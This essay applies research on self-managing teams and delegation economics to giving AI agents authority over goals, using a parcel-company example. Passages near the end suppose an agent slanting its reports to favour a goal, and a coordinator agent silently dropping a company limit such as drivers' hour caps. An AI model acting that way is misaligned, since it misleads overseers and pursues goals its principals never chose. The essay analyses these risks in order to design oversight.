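# What evidence from self-managing organizations implies for granting goal-setting autonomy to AI agents

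## What it means for a team or an AI agent to set its own goals

Goal-setting autonomy is the authority to choose what to pursue. Execution autonomy is the narrower authority to choose how to pursue a goal that someone else has set. Suppose a parcel company uses an AI agent, a language model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. If the company tells the agent to cut delivery times, the agent might redraw routes or change when vans leave the depot, and a manager could compare the month's average delivery time with the previous month's. If the company instead tells the agent to decide what the delivery business should improve, the agent has to choose between speed, damaged parcels, fuel costs, driver turnover and anything else it finds in the records. It also has to choose the number used to measure its success.

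The narrower instruction is also risky because its target omits limits the owners care about. They want faster deliveries, but without speeding, exhausted drivers or parcels left in the rain. Organizational intent is what the owners want overall, including limits that are not part of any single target. An agent with execution autonomy can hit its target and still miss this intent. Goal-setting autonomy requires the agent to work out the intent before it has a target.

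Companies have faced a similar choice with people for decades. In a survey published in 1994, the economist Paul Osterman found that more than half of the American manufacturers he asked used teams. A few firms have gone further and abolished the manager's job. Their experience is an obvious source of evidence about handing decisions to AI agents, but much of it concerns execution autonomy, even where the word "self-managing" suggests something wider.

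### Hackman's ladder of authority

J. Richard Hackman, a psychologist who studied work teams at Yale and Harvard, classified teams by the decisions they could make. *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness* (Hackman, 1983) described three types of team, and Hackman later added a fourth. *Towards a Taxonomy for Autonomy in Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Lassenius and Dingsøyr, 2025) restates the full scheme, in which each successive type of team has one more of four functions.

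| Function | Manager-led team | Self-managing team | Self-designing team | Self-governing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Team | Team | Team | Team |
| Managing the work process | Managers | Team | Team | Team |
| Designing the team and its context | Managers | Managers | Team | Team |
| Setting overall direction | Managers | Managers | Managers | Team |

Hackman's example of a manager-led team was a crew of flight attendants whose duties planners had set in advance, with a supervisor on board to watch. A faculty search committee manages itself because the university decides to seek a new professor and picks the committee, but the members organize the search. A mature factory team designs itself when it has earned the right to hire its own members and change its own task. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, gave three examples of self-governing teams: physicians in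 a small group practice, a professional string quartet and a family grocery store.

In this scheme, someone above a self-managing team sets its overall goals, and the team decides how to pursue them. Evidence that such teams work well would therefore only be about letting teams choose their methods. It could not by itself justify letting a team, or an AI agent, choose its own overall goals.

Hackman thought the limit was a good thing. In 1998 he advised managers to be "unapologetic and insistent" about the end states a team should pursue and to leave the means to the team. He argued that a clear direction aligns the team's efforts with those of the parent organization, gives members a criterion for choosing between methods, and motivates them. A team that receives all the authority may go in the wrong direction or fall into anarchy. In his book *Leading Teams*, excerpted by LeadershipNow,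 he made the stronger claim that self-management "is impossible unless someone in authority sets the direction". MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Lead a Self-Managing Team* takes the same position and adds that the team must report upward through one person who answers for its results.

For this advice, Hackman drew on field research, including an intensive study of 33 work groups, of which he judged that probably four were effective. He acknowledged that experiments on real teams are seldom possible, and that a firm that installs teams usually changes several other things at the same time. In 1983 he wrote that teams that choose their own purpose existed largely in cooperatives and worker-owned enterprises and were rare in traditional industry and public bureaucracies. The research on teams therefore includes few cases of people choosing their own ends, and it does not prove that such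 teams either fail or succeed.

The same pattern turns up in software development, where "self-organizing" teams are standard. The guide to Scrum, a popular method, defines a self-managing team as one whose members decide who does what, when and how. The definition doesn't include deciding what the work is for. Lassenius and Dingsøyr compared two frameworks for coordinating many such teams, LeSS and SAFe, and two companies from their own earlier case studies. In SAFe and in both companies, the organization above the teams controlled budgets and resource allocation. In both frameworks, teams had real freedom mostly in technical matters. Lassenius and Dingsøyr also find Hackman's ladder too coarse for this setting, because one decision often spans several levels. For example, a team may choose its own development process but still have to demonstrate its work at intervals set by someone higher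 up.

### Firms that remove the manager

Removing managers from a firm does not necessarily remove the limit. *Self-managing organizations* (Lee and Edmondson, 2017) defines such firms as those that hand authority down radically, through a formal system, and in every part of the organization. Each of these conditions excludes something that people easily confuse with self-management.

Radical decentralization means that nobody reports to a boss. Employees hold defined decision rights, and no one can override them by rank alone. An empowerment programme does not qualify, because the manager who delegates a decision can take it back, and often does in a conflict or crisis. The system is formal when written rules state who may decide what. These rules make a slide back into hierarchy visible, because anyone can point to the rule a former manager has broken, but they do not prevent it. The rules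 must also cover the whole organization, including its chief executive. Ordinary self-managed teams do not meet this condition, because they run their own work on the shop floor under an unchanged hierarchy.

A firm can be self-managing even if its employees don't choose its goals. Lee and Edmondson divide managerial authority into six areas: doing the work, monitoring it, allocating work and resources, designing the organization, managing personnel, and setting strategy. Only the first has to pass fully to employees for a firm to qualify. They then look at the three best-known firms without managers. At two of them, the online shoe retailer Zappos and the tomato processor Morning Star, the chief executive still set the strategy. At the third, the computer game maker Valve, employees choose which projects to join, and those choices determine the company's range of games, although executives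 decide occasional questions such as whether to enter a new market.

Martela, in *What Makes Self-managing Organizations Novel?*, gives a more bottom-up picture. He treats the self-managing organization as an ideal type in which employees have both the authority and the responsibility to identify the tasks that need doing. The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish small goals from overall strategy. A worker at a tomato-processing plant who decides that a sorting line needs rebuilding has set a small goal within a strategy that someone else chose. Martela expects self-managing organizations to do best where units depend little on one another, which is also where a badly chosen local goal would do the least harm to other units.

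Valve is nearer the top of Hackman's ladder, and Haier, a Chinese appliance maker whose small units keep their own profit accounts, may be too. Mondragon, a federation of Spanish cooperatives with more than 70,000 workers, has an elaborate process for building corporate strategy from the bottom up, and Lee and Edmondson would count it as a self-managing organization. Workers own Mondragon, as they do the grocery store and, usually, the small medical practice on Hackman's list, and there is a theory that might explain why.

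### Four rights inside one decision

Hackman's ladder sorts decisions by subject. It does not separate the person who proposes a goal from the person who approves it. For that, economists use a division of the decision process into four steps, which Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, set out as follows:

- Initiation is generating proposals for how to use resources and structure contracts.
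- Ratification is choosing which proposals to carry out.
- Implementation is carrying out the ratified decisions.
- Monitoring is measuring how the decision-makers perform and giving out the rewards.

A depot supervisor at a parcel company might propose reducing broken parcels as this year's goal. The directors choose this over a proposal about fuel, the supervisor changes how staff pack the vans, and an accountant counts the breakages. The right to take any one of these steps is a decision right, and different parties can hold different rights over the same decision.

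Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They asked why organizations survive when the people who make the important decisions bear little of the resulting gain or loss, and so may steer decisions toward their own interests. They proposed that surviving organizations of this kind separate management from control. People with detailed local knowledge propose and carry out decisions, because that knowledge is hard to pass on, and other people approve the decisions and check how they are carried out.

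Small firms can do without separating management from control. When only one or a few people have the relevant knowledge, it is cheaper to let them do both, and making them the owners provides the protection that separation otherwise would. A grocer who owns her shop loses her own money if she picks a foolish goal. This would explain why so many self-governing groups are also owners.

An AI agent bears no share of a company's profits or losses, so by Fama and Jensen's reasoning it belongs with the salaried manager, whose proposals somebody else ratifies, rather than with the grocer. The analogy is loose because their theory concerns people with private interests that contracts can only partly restrain, while an agent's aims come from its training and instructions. An agent may go wrong for reasons unrelated to self-interest, such as misreading what the owners meant. That is also a reason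 to have someone check its goals, but the check might need to look for different things.

The four rights also show that goal-setting autonomy comes in degrees. An agent that may suggest what the delivery business should improve, but must wait for a manager's decision, can only initiate goals. If its suggestions take effect unless somebody objects within a day, and nobody reads them, the agent in practice ratifies goals too.

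### How a multi-agent system works

The core of an AI agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A prompt in ordinary language gives the model its role, task and limits. The agent also has tools, which are pieces of software that can search a database, run code or send an order. When the model's output requests a tool, a surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

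In a multi-agent system, several such agents divide the work and communicate by sending messages or writing to files that the others can read. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their prompts and tools. Often one of them is a coordinator, which splits the task and assigns the parts. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, describe an arrangement in which one agent passes the user's request to a coordinator, which hands pieces to workers such as a planner, a retriever and a verifier. The simplest alternative is a single agent that picks every tool itself, but this agent needs a more capable model and, with a large set of tools, becomes more likely to call ones that do not exist.

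*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (September 2026) describes an experiment with such a team in detail. Four worker agents produce a business report. A researcher gathers product specifications and customer reviews, an analyst looks for patterns, a writer drafts the report, and a critic checks the draft for accuracy and quality. They share a workspace called the Blackboard, and a fifth agent acts as manager. In the hierarchical version, the manager can reject a worker's output and order it redone. In the flat version, the manager can only add non-binding comments. The flat manager also sees only the latest piece of work instead of the whole Blackboard, and the work passes through the team once, so the two versions differ in more than the manager's authority.

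Both versions rank low on Hackman's ladder. A manager who can send work back has some control over how the team carries out its task, but neither manager can change the subject of the report. The experimenters also set the standard of success. Five language models scored the reports using a guide that gave top marks for usefulness only when every recommendation stated who should do what, when, and with what impact. An experiment on "flat" and "hierarchical" agent teams can thus have the same limit as the research on self-managing human teams, since it varies who decides how to do the work while keeping the goal fixed.

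Comparing companies with agent systems, Xian and colleagues state that management determines the goals of a for-profit firm and that the user or provider determines those of an agent system. This seems to be the normal arrangement. Their statement is a general description, not a survey of deployed systems, but it fits how developers build them.

### Where a goal could enter the system

Even when a person supplies the overall goal, a multi-agent system makes smaller choices that can amount to setting one.

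The simplest case is the choice of tasks. If agents pick items from a list the depot manager wrote, they decide only the order of work. If they may add items to the list, they initiate goals. If they may also start on those items, they ratify the goals too.

Sub-goals are harder to classify. A coordinator that has to cut delivery times might tell a worker agent to shorten the time that drivers spend at each stop. This instruction is a means for the coordinator but the goal for the worker, and perhaps the only goal the worker is ever given. Whether a choice concerns ends or means therefore depends on the level at which it is viewed, in firms as much as in software. A workable test is whether whoever makes the choice could abandon the objective they received. The coordinator cannot drop delivery time in favour of fuel costs, so it has execution autonomy only. Yet a poor sub-goal can do as much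 damage as a poor goal. For example, drivers who must save seconds at every delivery will no longer wait for customers to answer the door.

Whoever controls a budget can set priorities without anyone stating them. An agent system's budget includes money, computing time and calls to the model. Suppose the parcel company asks for faster deliveries and fewer breakages, and the coordinator puts nine-tenths of its budget into route planning. It has ranked speed above preventing breakages, though no instruction contains that ranking. Developers' time sets priorities at Valve in a similar way, since the company makes the games that developers choose to work on.

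Some systems also let a coordinator agent create other agents, write their prompts, select their tools and decide what to tell them about the purpose of the work. In Hackman's terms this is team design, which makes the system self-designing while the user still sets the direction. But each new agent learns that direction from the coordinator's prompt. If the company's instruction capped drivers' hours and the coordinator leaves the cap out, the new agent will plan routes toward a goal that nobody at the company chose.

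## When handing decisions down beats central control

People who work close to a problem usually know things about it that their superiors don't, but they may also want something slightly different. For example, if head office lets a depot decide, the decision will fit local conditions but lean toward what the depot's staff prefer, whereas head office would pursue the right aim using second-hand information. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, and a simple version of it can be described with three numbers.

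### A simple model of delegation

Suppose the parcel company must set a target for average delivery time at one of its depots. The best target is the one the owners would choose if they knew everything about the local roads and freight. The depot's staff know these things, but their pay depends on speed, so they would set a target b minutes faster than the best one, where b is their bias. Head office has no such bias. It estimates the best target from the depot's reports, and its estimates are right on average but often too high or too low.

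Suppose too that the loss from a wrong target grows with the square of the error, so missing by eight minutes is four times as bad as missing by four. If the depot decides, the error is always b minutes and the loss is b². The depot's choice may also harm others, for instance if its vans crowd a sorting centre that other depots use. If this spillover is s, the total loss from delegation is b² + s.

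If head office decides and losses are squared, its average loss is v, the variance of whatever it still doesn't know after reading the reports. Lecture slides on strategic communication from MIT OpenCourseWare state the same result for a decision-maker who relies on someone else's messages. Head office should therefore delegate when b² + s is smaller than v.

Let v be 36, which means that head office typically misses the best target by about six minutes.

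| Bias b | Spillover s | Loss if the depot decides | Loss if head office decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 36 | Delegate |
| 8 | 0 | 64 | 36 | Keep control |
| 4 | 25 | 41 | 36 | Keep control |

Without spillovers, the depot should decide as long as its bias is under six minutes. With a bias of four minutes, delegation is still better for spillovers of up to 20. The third row matters most for a firm with many units, because only the spillovers differ from the first row, while the depot's bias and head office's information stay the same.

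This is a simplification. It turns the decision into a single number, whereas choosing a goal often means weighing things that have no common scale, such as speed and unbroken parcels. It also ignores that the depot's staff may investigate less if they expect head office to overrule them. And it treats v as fixed, when v should rise with b, because biased staff have a reason to slant their reports if head office acts on them.

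### When the unit shades its reports

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information still gets through when people slant their messages this way. They studied "cheap talk", meaning messages that people can send without giving anything up and that the receiver cannot check.

For example, suppose the depot's best target could be anything from 30 to 54 minutes, with every value equally likely, and the staff want a target four minutes below the best one. Head office could not believe an exact figure from them, because staff who knew that 45 minutes was best would report 41. Head office would expect this and add the four minutes back, so the staff would lower their report further.

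Staff can convey only a coarse message. They can say that conditions are "ordinary", which head office takes to mean a best target between 30 and 50, or "very slow", which it takes to mean one between 50 and 54. Head office then sets the target at the middle of the range, 40 or 52. Staff whose best target is exactly 50 would like 46, which is halfway between 40 and 52, so they don't mind which message they send. Staff with a lower best target prefer to say "ordinary", and those with a higher one prefer "very slow". Nobody gains by lying, so head office can believe both messages.

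These messages reduce head office's variance from 48 to 28, but delegation would give a loss of only 16, the square of the four-minute bias. If the bias rises to seven minutes, no message is believable. Head office then ignores the reports and sets 42, for a loss of 48, compared with 49 under delegation. In this example, central control starts to do better than delegation only after the reports have become worthless.

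Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved a more general version. He compared delegating to a better-informed agent with keeping the decision and asking that agent for advice, and showed that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, give the intuition that a given bias distorts the agent's advice far more than it would distort the agent's own decision.

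Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is in tension with Fama and Jensen's argument that one party should propose and another should approve, but both can be right, depending on what the approver knows. A veto held by someone with little information stops few bad proposals and gives the proposer a reason to distort good ones.

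The proof requires the agent's bias to be common knowledge. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias is uncertain, and found that keeping control and asking for advice can then be better than delegating. People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that laboratory subjects usually reveal more than a purely strategic sender would, perhaps because some dislike lying.

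### Delegating a limited set of choices

A manager can also delegate a choice but rule out some of the options. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory. A manager and a worker had to pick one of three projects, A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, the same project paid both of them the most. In the fourth, A paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, C paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B paid each of them 80.

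Whether the manager should restrict the worker depends on how likely the fourth situation is. If its probability is 40%, and the other three are equally likely, a worker with a free choice earns the manager 60 on average. Forbidding C raises this to 70, because in the conflict the worker now settles for B. Allowing only A gives 64. Forbidding C sometimes rules out the best project for both of them, but at this level of conflict the manager still does better on average. If the chance of conflict falls below 30%, she should allow all three projects. If it rises above about 48%, she should allow only A.

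The participants partly followed this logic. Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether managers delegated at all, and they often kept the decision and asked the worker for a message instead. This was more reasonable than the theory suggests, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted.

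In goal-setting, this middle option lets a company rule out the few goals that would do serious harm and leave the rest to the depot, instead of writing all the depot's goals or accepting whatever it chooses. The company has to know in advance which goals would do serious harm.

### When units affect each other

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) showed in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that handing decisions down can beat central control even when spillovers are large, if the units can talk to each other. In the simple model, a large enough spillover always favours central control.

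Their firm has two divisions. Each loses money when its decision fits local conditions badly, and also when the two decisions are far apart. A multinational, for example, might save on manufacturing by selling the same product everywhere but lose sales where tastes differ. For the first division, with decision d₁, local conditions θ₁ and the other division's decision d₂, the loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

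where δ measures how much coordination matters. Each division's manager sees only the conditions in his own division. He cares about both divisions' profits but puts a weight λ on his own, where λ = ½ means that he cares about them equally and λ = 1 that he cares only about his own. Under central control, both managers send messages to an unbiased head office, which makes both decisions. Under decentralization, they send messages to each other and each makes his own decision.

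Alonso and colleagues prove three results about this firm:

- If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralization wins however much coordination matters.
- If coordination matters little enough, decentralization wins however biased the managers are.
- Central control wins only when coordination needs and bias are both large.

The first result is surprising, and it arises because the need for coordination affects how much managers exaggerate. When coordination becomes more important, head office gives less weight to each division's circumstances and imposes a compromise. Managers expect this, so they exaggerate their circumstances more. If the managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes each one more willing to listen to the other, because a clash would hurt them both. They then have less to gain from exaggerating.

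The paper's formulas also give the size of the difference. The table shows the losses as a share of the total variance in local conditions.

| Weight on own division (λ) | Importance of coordination (δ) | Loss under central control | Loss under decentralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.454 | 0.478 |

Decentralization has only a tiny advantage in the first row, so a firm in that position could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as the cost of running a head office. The gap in the third row is larger and favours central control.

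The proof assumes two divisions of equal size, simultaneous decisions and a single round of messages. The firm can commit in advance to who decides, but not to how it will use the messages. Alonso and colleagues find that decentralization can still outperform central control, even when coordination is very important, if the divisions differ somewhat in size or in how much they need coordination. The head office in their model is unbiased and has no trouble processing information, which if anything favours central control.

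In 1923 the president of General Motors, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while the division managers kept their authority. Alonso and colleagues cite this as a case of coordination without centralization, but they also list firms, including Procter & Gamble, that centralized when they needed more coordination. Their model is consistent with both outcomes, so neither kind of case confirms it.

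### Formal and real authority

A company can keep the right to decide and still lose control of its decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A board of directors may have the right to reject any project, but if its members haven't had time to study the projects, they will approve whatever the executives suggest.

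In their model, a manager and an employee each try to find out which of several projects is good, and each is more likely to succeed with more effort. If the manager succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the employee recommends. If she fails, it is rational for her to approve the employee's suggestion, because some projects are bad enough that guessing would be worse, and the employee's favourite usually has some value to her too. The employee then has real authority without formal authority. For example, if the manager understands one proposal in ten, an informed employee in effect decides the other nine.

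Giving the employee formal authority makes him work harder to find a good project. Suppose his favourite project is worth 100 to him, the manager's favourite is worth 50 to him, and the manager finds her favourite half the time. If she has the final say, his search matters only when hers fails. Finding his favourite then brings him 100 instead of nothing, so on average it is worth 50. If he has the final say, finding his favourite always brings him 100. Failing to find it still brings him 25 on average, because half the time the manager can suggest hers, so finding his favourite is worth 75 more than failing. However, his favourite then goes ahead even when the manager knows of a better project.

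Anything that makes it harder for the manager to intervene has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole discuss cases where a decision is urgent, where several superiors must agree before overruling someone, and where a manager has too many subordinates to watch. They argue that the best-run organizations are, in a sense, always overloaded, because an overloaded manager interferes less and her subordinates show more initiative.

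An organization chart may not show who actually sets goals. If a director must approve every depot's goals but signs without reading them, the depots still set their own goals. Conversely, a depot with the formal right to choose its goals may follow every hint from head office because its manager hopes for a promotion. Studies that classify firms by their written rules can therefore put them in the wrong group.

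### An experiment on choosing what to pursue

All of these models assume that the unit knows something useful that the centre doesn't. Whether letting people choose their own goals improves their work is a separate, empirical question. The closest test is a field experiment in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023).

The experiment ran in 2016 and 2017 in a compulsory business course for engineering students at a German university. Over 11 weeks, 310 teams, usually of three students, each developed a business idea and wrote a pitch deck, the short set of slides that founders show to investors. Of the 939 students who enrolled, 25 dropped out. Neither the students nor their tutors knew they were in an experiment.

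Boss and colleagues randomly divided the students into four groups. In the first, the course organizers put students in random teams and gave each team one of 15 ideas, which the researchers had tested beforehand for quality. Students in the second group chose only their teammates, those in the third chose only their idea, and those in the fourth chose both. The organizers taught the groups at different times or in different wings of the building to stop them from mixing. Any idea a team chose had to solve a problem or add value, reach a market and bring in revenue.

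Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the pitch decks without seeing the students' names. Three judges scored each deck for novelty, feasibility, market potential, chance of success and whether they would invite the team to a meeting. Each judge also divided an imaginary million dollars among the decks. Boss and colleagues combined these scores into an index and compared each group with the students who had chosen nothing. The differences below are in standard deviations. The adjusted figures account for differences between judges, tutors and semesters, and for the order in which the judges read the decks.

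| What the team chose | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Teams that chose only their idea did best. Judges made an average imaginary investment of about $31,000 in them, compared with $14,000 in teams that chose nothing. The effect of choosing teammates is less certain, because it is close to zero before the adjustments and only marginally significant in the most cautious analysis. The effect of choosing both isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. If the effects of the two freedoms had added up, these teams would have gained about 0.60.

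The advantage of teams that chose their own idea seems to have come from what they did with it over the following weeks, not from a better starting idea. When Boss and colleagues asked online raters to compare one-paragraph summaries of 15 of the students' ideas with the 15 assigned ideas, the ratings did not differ significantly. Teams that chose their idea reported a better fit with their interests and skills, but this fit accounted for only about 13% of the improvement. Boss and colleagues suspect that motivation accounts for part of the rest, though they had no reliable measure of it.

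Overconfidence may explain why teams that chose both their members and their idea did worse than teams that chose only their idea. Teams that chose both rated their own chance of success almost 14 percentage points higher than the baseline teams rated theirs, although the judges saw no significant difference. Friends who love their own idea may stop looking for its faults. But the experiment did not vary confidence, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. Friends also tend to resemble each other, but the lack of diversity in these teams didn't explain the drop.

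In the simple model, v was large in this experiment because the organizers assigned ideas at random, using no information about the students. Boss and colleagues defend this by pointing out that managers often know little about who would suit a new task, and that other researchers consider a random structure hard to beat. Still, a manager who knew her staff would probably have chosen better than a lottery, so the gain from delegation would have been smaller.

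Spillovers, however, were close to zero, because no team's idea could use up another team's budget or annoy its customers. Teams also had no owner whose wider intent they could violate, beyond the three conditions every idea had to meet. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can do better work on a goal they have chosen within limits set by someone else, but it doesn't measure how often a company's units would choose goals that harm the rest of the firm. The participants were also students, and a good pitch deck is only a first step toward a good business.

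### Other field evidence and the problem of famous firms

Studies of working organizations have mostly tested narrower kinds of freedom. Oriana Bandiera and co-authors found in an experiment with public purchasing officers in Pakistan that officers with more discretion paid lower prices for standard supplies such as stationery. The savings were larger where the officials who checked purchases had been slow to approve them. This is strong evidence about who should control a purchase, but the officers did not set their offices' goals.

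Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors compared manufacturers during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. In the hardest-hit industries, firms whose plant managers had more authority before the crisis did better than centralized ones. This fits the simple model, since a crisis makes old reports less useful and so raises v. But the firms were not randomly assigned their structures, and the plant managers were still working toward their companies' existing aims.

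The results for teams and start-ups are less favorable. Toby Wall and co-authors followed the introduction of autonomous workgroups at a British factory in the 1980s. The workers became more satisfied with their jobs, but their individual motivation and performance did not consistently improve. Saerom Lee's 2022 study of video game start-ups linked flat structures to more creative games but weaker commercial results. Founders choose their own structures, so differences between founders who prefer flat firms and those who don't may explain part of that pattern.

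The best-known evidence for self-management comes from famous firms such as Valve, Morning Star and Haier, not from experiments or large samples. These firms are a selected sample, because people write books about unusual firms that succeed and rarely about firms that try the same thing and fail. Firms also tend to decentralize when they expect it to suit them. Even a celebrated case can change later. Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker, let its staff choose their projects and then partly withdrew that freedom.

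The bias gets worse if decentralization makes results more variable, as choosing an idea did in the experiment by Boss and colleagues. Imagine 1,000 centralized and 1,000 decentralized firms with the same average performance, but with a standard deviation one and a half times as large among the decentralized firms. If performance follows a bell curve, about 23 decentralized firms and only one or two centralized firms will be more than three of the centralized group's standard deviations above the average. Decentralization does nothing for the average firm in this example, and it adds as many extreme failures as extreme successes. But anyone who studied only the 24 most successful firms would find that nearly all were decentralized and might conclude that decentralization improves performance.

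Case studies are still useful for showing how a mechanism works or that something is possible. Valve shows that a company can make money while letting developers choose their projects, but its success isn't enough to estimate how likely another company is to do the same.

### How the trade-off changes for AI agents

None of these studies measured AI agents. The model is still useful for identifying which quantities to look for, and both v and b are likely to be different for an agent than for a human team.

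Human knowledge is often hard to pass on because much of it consists of habits and impressions. An agent that plans deliveries works mainly from text, which the company can copy in full to a manager or another agent. If v measured only what the centre cannot find out, it could be close to zero for such an agent.

A manager cannot read ten thousand delivery notes every morning. Her attention is the limit, as it is for the overloaded manager in Aghion and Tirole's model. If she approves an agent's proposed goals without understanding them, the agent has real authority over those goals, regardless of company policy. She could ask a second agent to read the notes for her, but a copy of the same model may make the same mistakes.

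In Dessein's theory, delegation beats central control because informed people slant their reports to get the decision they want. That reason may not apply to an AI agent that has misread what the owners want, because it may still report accurately on the roads and the freight. In the earlier example, accurate reports would let head office set the best target every time and lose nothing, while delegation would still lose 16. The company should then use the agent as an adviser and keep the decision, unless the manager's time is worth more than the loss she prevents. If the agent slants its reports to favour a particular goal, Dessein's argument applies again. A developer can test for slanted reports by asking the agent about cases where the developer already knows the facts.

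Aghion and Tirole argue that people search less when they expect someone to overrule them. This probably applies less well to AI agents, because a company can instruct an agent to search just as thoroughly whether or not a manager will review the result, and can check the record of what the agent looked at.

The bias b is harder to estimate. Head office can guess which way the depot's staff are biased because it knows how it pays them. An agent has no pay scheme to inspect, and its bias may vary from one task to the next. This variation adds to the expected loss from delegation, which is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If an agent's targets are four minutes too fast on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, the expected loss is 16 + 25 = 41. That is more than the 36 head office would lose by deciding for itself, whereas with a steady bias of four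 minutes the loss would be only 16. Rush and colleagues' result for experts of uncertain bias is consistent with this.

An agent's bias may, however, be easier to correct than a person's once someone has measured it. If head office added four minutes to every target its staff proposed, they would soon notice and propose faster ones. An agent with a fixed tendency would not adjust its proposals in this way. Suppose the company lets the agent set targets for a sample of depots where the owners have already worked out the best target, and finds that the agent's targets are four minutes too fast on average. Adding four minutes to its later targets removes the 16 that the bias contributed to the expected loss, leaving 25. Without spillovers, delegation now beats central control.

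Testing an agent on sample choices works only for choices that resemble the sample. The owners must be able to state the right answers for the sample, and the agent must behave the same way when the choice is real. Both assumptions are reasonable for a delivery target, but much less so if the agent has to decide whether delivery times should matter to the depot at all, because the owners may not have worked that out themselves.

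## Giving each unit its own profit account

A company that can't say what each depot should improve can still decide how to measure success. It can give each depot its own income statement, let it buy from and sell to other parts of the company, and pay its staff according to its profit. The staff then choose their own goals, and the owners rely on local profit as a proxy for the organization's intent. If fewer broken parcels would bring in more business than faster vans, the staff have a reason to find that out, and head office doesn't need to know it.

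In the simple model of delegation, giving each unit its own profit account should reduce both the bias and the spillover. Staff paid from the depot's profit should be less biased toward speed than staff paid a speed bonus. And if the depot has to pay for whatever it takes from other units, its staff should treat the spillover as a cost of their own, but only if the internal prices are right.

### How an internal price can mislead a unit

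A transfer price is the price one unit of a firm pays another. The payment cancels out in the firm's total profit, since one unit's cost is the other's income, but it can change what the units do.

Suppose a depot can send its parcels either to the company's own sorting centre or to an outside contractor. Sorting one more parcel costs the centre $2 in labour and electricity. The centre charges $5 because it also has to cover the rent on its building, which the company owes whether or not the parcel arrives. The contractor charges $4. The depot handles 10,000 parcels a month.

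| | Company's own centre | Contractor | Effect of switching on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the depot pays | $50,000 | $40,000 | +$10,000 |
| What the centre earns above its extra costs | $30,000 | $0 | −$30,000 |
| What the company pays in extra costs | $20,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |

The depot's staff read their account correctly, switch to the contractor and collect a bonus, but the company is $20,000 a month worse off. The centre must then recover the same rent from fewer parcels. If it raises its price to do so, other depots will switch too.

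The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the remedy in 1956. If there is no outside market for the service, the transfer price should equal the selling unit's cost of supplying one more item. At a price of $2, the depot stays with the centre. But the centre then earns nothing toward its rent and reports a loss every month, which is hard on a manager whose pay depends on profit. The right price can also change when the centre is full. If each of the depot's parcels then displaces one from an outside customer who would have paid $4, it costs the company $4. The centre's staff know best whether it is full, and they have a reason to say that it is. So giving units their own accounts doesn't stop slanted reports, because the staff can now slant what they report about costs.

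Some spillovers have no price. If one depot's drivers leave parcels in the rain, customers may stop using the company in other towns, and no unit bills the depot for the lost business.

### Haier's microenterprises

Several firms have tried internal markets, including Zappos after it removed its managers, but Haier has probably gone furthest among large manufacturers. Its chairman, Zhang Ruimin, began the change in 2005 under the name Rendanheyi, which loosely means the integration of people and goals. *Management Innovation Made in China* (Frynas, Mol and Mellahi, 2018) traces how it developed. Haier first set up business units with their own performance measures. In 2010 it began forming teams of 10 to 20 people. These teams could recruit members and divide bonuses, but headquarters set their baseline targets and members still drew a basic salary. Zhang thought the salary made people less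 entrepreneurial. In 2014 Haier replaced the teams with microenterprises, typically of six to eight people, whose pay depends entirely on the unit's results.

The leader of a microenterprise owns a small stake in it and decides on contracts, budgets and hiring. About 200 microenterprises sell to customers. Most of the others supply those 200 with parts, transport or services, but the sellers may buy from outside firms instead. Even the corporate legal team charges other units for drawing up contracts. Frynas and colleagues call the leader's autonomy absolute, but they report that headquarters still sets the whole organization's strategic direction and allocates its resources.

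Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini reported in Harvard Business Review in 2018 that Haier sets a unit's "leading targets" at several times the growth of its market, rather than basing them on the unit's results from the year before. A unit that needs a component or a service invites bids from internal suppliers, and part of what the winner earns depends on how well the final product sells. A factory team that makes cheap but unreliable compressors should therefore lose money when customers return the refrigerators. A unit that misses its baseline targets for three months in a row gets a new leader.

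A microenterprise can choose which customer problem to solve and which product to make, but someone else sets growth and profit as the measures of its success. It still has more autonomy to set goals than the teams on Hackman's ladder usually have.

Van der Lecq (2020) reports in *Why Haier Introduced Ecosystems And How They Work* that microenterprises were sometimes so focused on their own success that they cooperated too little, as we would expect from the sorting-centre example. This became a problem when some wanted to sell products that worked together. Sun Hang, who worked in a refrigerator unit, thought that the refrigerator would eventually become outdated and that customers wanted help with buying, storing and preparing food. A refrigerator unit could not provide all of that alone.

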